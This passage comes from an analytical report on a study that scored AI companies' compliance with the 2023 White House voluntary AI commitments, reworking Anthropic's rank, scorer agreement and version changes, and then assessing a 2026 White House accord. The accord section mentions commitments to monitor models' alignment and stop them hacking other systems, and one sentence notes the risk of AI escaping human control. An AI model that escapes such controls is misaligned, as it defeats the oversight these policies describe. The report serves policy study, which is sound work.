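The researchers considered a project that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans helped draft a constitution for an AI system, a set of principles for how it should behave. Anthropic said the aim was to bring a wider range of human perspectives into a model's training. The project gathered participants' views on what they wanted from AI and wasn't meant to teach them how it works. Some may have learned something anyway, but the promise was about citizens in general,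 and 1,000 people is a tiny share of them. Meta ran a similar forum on the rules for AI chatbots and got a 0 for the same reason.

For most other companies, the researchers found no relevant evidence or no program aimed at citizens. Microsoft got a 0 because its series on how AI could help with global issues was a one-time event. OpenAI's 0 is more debatable. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but the researchers gave OpenAI a 0 because the fund was described as improving people's understanding of what AI can do, not of its nature, limitations or impact. That is a harsh reading of a promise to help citizens understand the technology. Anthropic's project had no educational part, so it would have failed under a more lenient reading too.

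Anthropic's most relevant work since then is the Economic Index, which tracks how people use AI across the economy. Anthropic had published six editions by July 2026, based on millions of anonymised conversations with Claude, and it releases the underlying data. It presents the Index as a resource for economists and policy experts rather than the general public. Anthropic has also published Claude's constitution, which describes the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have but isn't a course on what AI can and can't do.

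## Anthropic's rank and how firmly the study supports it

Anthropic ranked second of 16 companies, only one point behind OpenAI and one point ahead of Google. The evidence for placing it in the top four is much stronger than the evidence for placing it second.

| Company | Points (of 30) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% |
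| Amazon | 20 | 66.7% |
| Meta | 20 | 66.7% |
| Average of all 16 | 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple (last) | 4 | 13.3% |

The top six companies are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged about 74%, and the other ten about 41%. Each member earned two points for information sharing through membership alone, but that explains at most 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups.

Wang and colleagues also found that companies that signed earlier tended to do better. The July 2023 signatories averaged about 69% and the September signatories a little over 40%. Both groups had at least 15 months before the cut-off, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the promises better. That seems plausible, and it means Anthropic's rank is weak evidence of whether the commitments changed anything, since Anthropic might have published model cards and run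 a bug bounty without signing.

### Anthropic against OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI scored the same on each of the first five commitments, and each earned 15 of the 16 points available across them. Anthropic leads by 7 points to 5 on public reporting. OpenAI leads by 3 to 2 on societal-risk research and by 2 to 0 on society's greatest challenges.

They differ on seven individual indicators:

| Only Anthropic got the point | Only OpenAI got the point |
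|---|---|
| Insider threat program | Limiting access to model weights |
| Reporting limitations | Advancing privacy |
| Reporting appropriate uses | Research on society's greatest challenges |
| | Education and training |

Someone who mainly wants companies to explain what their models can't do would have a reason to rank Anthropic first. OpenAI's lead comes mostly from work that has little to do with the safety of a particular model.

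Several of the scoring decisions are also doubtful. The researchers probably overlooked Anthropic's evidence on privacy, and with that point the two companies would tie at 25. If they had also accepted its evidence on access to weights, Anthropic would lead by one. But OpenAI has a good claim to the point for limitations, and the published reason for giving Anthropic the point on red-teaming coverage doesn't show full coverage. Changing all four scores would add one point to each company's total, so OpenAI would still lead, 26 to 25.

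### The rank under other scoring rules

Wang and colleagues published every individual score and noted that others could use them to calculate different totals. The first two rows below are from their paper. The other rows are recalculated from its published points.

| Scoring rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Anthropic's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every indicator counts equally (the study's rule) | 83.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 2nd |
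| Every commitment counts equally | 85.0% | 77.1% | 72.2% | 73.5% | 2nd |
| Provenance left out for Anthropic only | 83.3% | 76.9% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 2nd, nearly tied |
| Provenance left out for everyone | 80.8% | 76.9% | 73.1% | 69.2% | 2nd |
| Bounty commitment counted once | 82.8% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 72.4% | Tied 2nd |
| Bounty counted once, provenance left out for Anthropic only | 82.8% | 76.0% | 79.3% | 72.4% | 3rd |

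In the study, a commitment counts for more if the researchers split it into more indicators. Weighting all commitments equally would widen OpenAI's lead over Anthropic from 3 percentage points to 8. Public reporting, where Anthropic got a perfect score, would fall from 23% of the total to 12.5%, and society's greatest challenges, where it got zero, would count for more. Equal weighting isn't obviously fairer. The White House didn't rank its commitments, but few people would consider an education program as important as red-teaming.

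The provenance rows deal with Anthropic's four default points. Leaving out the provenance indicators for Anthropic alone gives it 20 of 26 points, nearly level with Google. This is probably a better comparison than leaving them out for every company, which would also remove Google's credit for its watermarking system, SynthID.

If either kind of bounty is enough, as the White House text allows, Anthropic and Google both have 23 of 29. Also making the provenance change puts Google ahead.

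None of these rules puts Anthropic first or below third. Only a much harsher rule would put it below third, such as one that gave it zeros for not watermarking images it doesn't make. Anthropic would then score 66.7%, the same as Amazon and Meta, but it would be penalised for a promise it hadn't broken.

### How often the scorers agreed

The two scorers initially gave the same answer in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement", which is too generous because two people answering yes-or-no questions will often agree by chance.

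About 53% of the final scores are 1. If both scorers had assigned 1s at random at that rate, they would both have given a 1 in about 28% of cases (0.533 × 0.533) and a 0 in about 22% (0.467 × 0.467), so they would have agreed about half the time by chance.

Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

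κ = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

A kappa of 0 means the scorers agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. On a commonly used scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" agreement, and "substantial" agreement starts at 0.61. The 0.51 is an estimate because it uses the final scores in place of each scorer's first-round scores, but this substitution has little effect. If one scorer had given points 45% of the time and the other 61%, kappa would be 0.52.

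The number of disputed scores matters more for the ranking than the label does. The scorers disagreed on 117 decisions, about seven per company. All four authors then discussed these cases, which presumably improved the results. On the pessimistic assumption that the discussions were no better than coin tosses, a company's total would typically vary by a little over one point, and the gap between two companies by about two.

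Anthropic's one-point gaps to OpenAI and Google are well within that range. Its four-point lead over Amazon and Meta is harder to explain as luck, and its eight-point lead over the average company almost certainly isn't. (This only covers disagreements between the scorers. It doesn't cover mistakes they both made, such as missing a relevant document.)

### Numbers that changed between versions

Wang and colleagues posted the first version on 11 August 2025 and the revision on 24 September. In the text of the first version, Anthropic ties for first place with OpenAI and Microsoft at 83.3%, and Google has 80%. But the table of individual scores in that version already has Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%.

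So the 83.3% was a slip in the text, and the researchers didn't lower Anthropic's score in the revision. The first version's average for Frontier Model Forum members confirms this. Wang and colleagues put it at 74.4%, which matches the table, but the scores listed in the text would average 77.2%.

The average for weight security rose from 17% to 23% when the researchers replaced Palantir's three zeros with default points. That also raised Palantir's overall score by ten percentage points, although the company hadn't done anything new. The decision may be fair to a company that doesn't develop frontier models, but it makes the industry look better at protecting weights than the evidence suggests.

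The overall average rose from 52.3% to 53.3%, a total of five points across all companies, of which three are Palantir's and two are for information sharing. Wang and colleagues' abstract on the website of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, still has the older averages of 52% overall and 17% for weight security. None of this affects Anthropic's 24 points.

### Criticism and other assessments

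Many of the objections to the study appear in the paper itself, including the main one, that a company may have kept a promise without publishing evidence. Readers can see other problems only by comparing the entries for different companies. These include the uneven standard for access to weights and the lenient one for Anthropic's red-teaming coverage.

Grant Fergusson and Zach Stein-Perlman spoke to Transformer in 2024, a year before the study came out, so they were criticizing the commitments and how the companies carried them out rather than the study. Other people told Transformer that the commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies.

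Brandie Nonnecke, director of the CITRIS Policy Lab at UC Berkeley, took a similar view in Heikkilä (2024), *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year*. Nonnecke argued that without comprehensive federal legislation, the best the US could do was demand that companies follow through. Grading the companies is one way to make that demand.

Heikkilä's reporting for *MIT Technology Review* relied mainly on the companies' own answers, with comments from outside researchers. Wang and colleagues write that Heikkilä found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting. They say their own findings largely agree.

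This is only partly true. In Wang and colleagues' scores, the first seven signatories did better on public reporting (76%) than on red-teaming (57%), the reverse of what Heikkilä found. One explanation is that some reporting indicators are very easy to meet. For example, all 16 companies got the point for reporting capabilities, which the researchers attribute to market incentives. Anthropic doesn't fit Heikkilä's pattern either, since it got full marks in all three of the weaker areas.

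Two other projects grade AI companies regularly, but they measure different things from the White House study. The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 indicators to grade what developers disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do, and how people use them. It covers data and computing power, which the 30 White House indicators do not. A company could therefore keep all eight commitments and still get a poor transparency score.

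The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader than the Stanford study and relies more on judgment. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded companies on 37 indicators in six categories, Axios reported. The industry's weakest category was existential safety, which concerns the risk that advanced AI escapes human control or threatens humanity's survival. The White House commitments barely address this risk, apart from red-teaming for self-replication, so Anthropic's 80% is very weak evidence of how well it handles existential safety.

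### The authors' recommendations and the 2026 pledge

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, targeted and publicly verifiable. A precise commitment specifies its goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. A targeted one fits the company's role, so a firm that doesn't develop models wouldn't have to promise to protect model weights. The public would verify compliance through the companies' six-month reports. The researchers also want companies to clarify in these reports what they would have done without the commitments.

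Anthropic has since signed another White House pledge that can be judged by these standards. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which he called "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

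The companies agreed to set up controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended), and to give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking other systems. They also agreed to independent assessments and to progress reviews by an independent board committee. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce these commitments. Trump described them as "morally binding", and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement "a start".

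The accord originally had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
| Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical safeguards | End of December 2026 |
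| Adopt minimum standards for these safeguards | End of January 2027 |
| "Aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance | End of January 2027 |

These are more precise than most of the 2023 promises. A scorer could readily check whether a company had hired an auditor by a certain day, but would find it much harder to decide what counts as a minimum standard or how much authority the monitoring team needs. The 2023 promise about "empowering trust and safety teams" posed the same difficulty. The last item only requires companies to "aim" to hold a meeting, so a company could miss the date and still keep its promise.

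The accord is also better targeted, mostly because fewer companies signed it. Palantir and Salesforce are not among them. But Nvidia, which mainly sells chips although it also releases models, has the same deadlines as Anthropic. The 2024 White House commitments against image-based sexual abuse were more targeted, giving Meta and Microsoft different obligations that reflected the platforms they run. Amazon and Microsoft, both in the study's top six, did not sign the accord.

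Outside auditors could address the biggest weakness of the 2023 commitments, which is that nobody was in charge of checking them. How well this works depends largely on who the auditors are and what they get to see. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns of a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance services and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the concern is reasonable when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

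Opinions on the accord as a whole also differ. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects the voluntary approach. He told NPR, in remarks Duball quotes, that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm.

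The accord still falls short of what Wang and colleagues recommend on public verification. The roadmap is the only item on the December list that companies must announce. None of the deadlines requires them to publish the auditors' findings, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If Anthropic names an auditor by 31 December, a scorer using the study's method could give it the point for hiring one before the auditor has examined any models.
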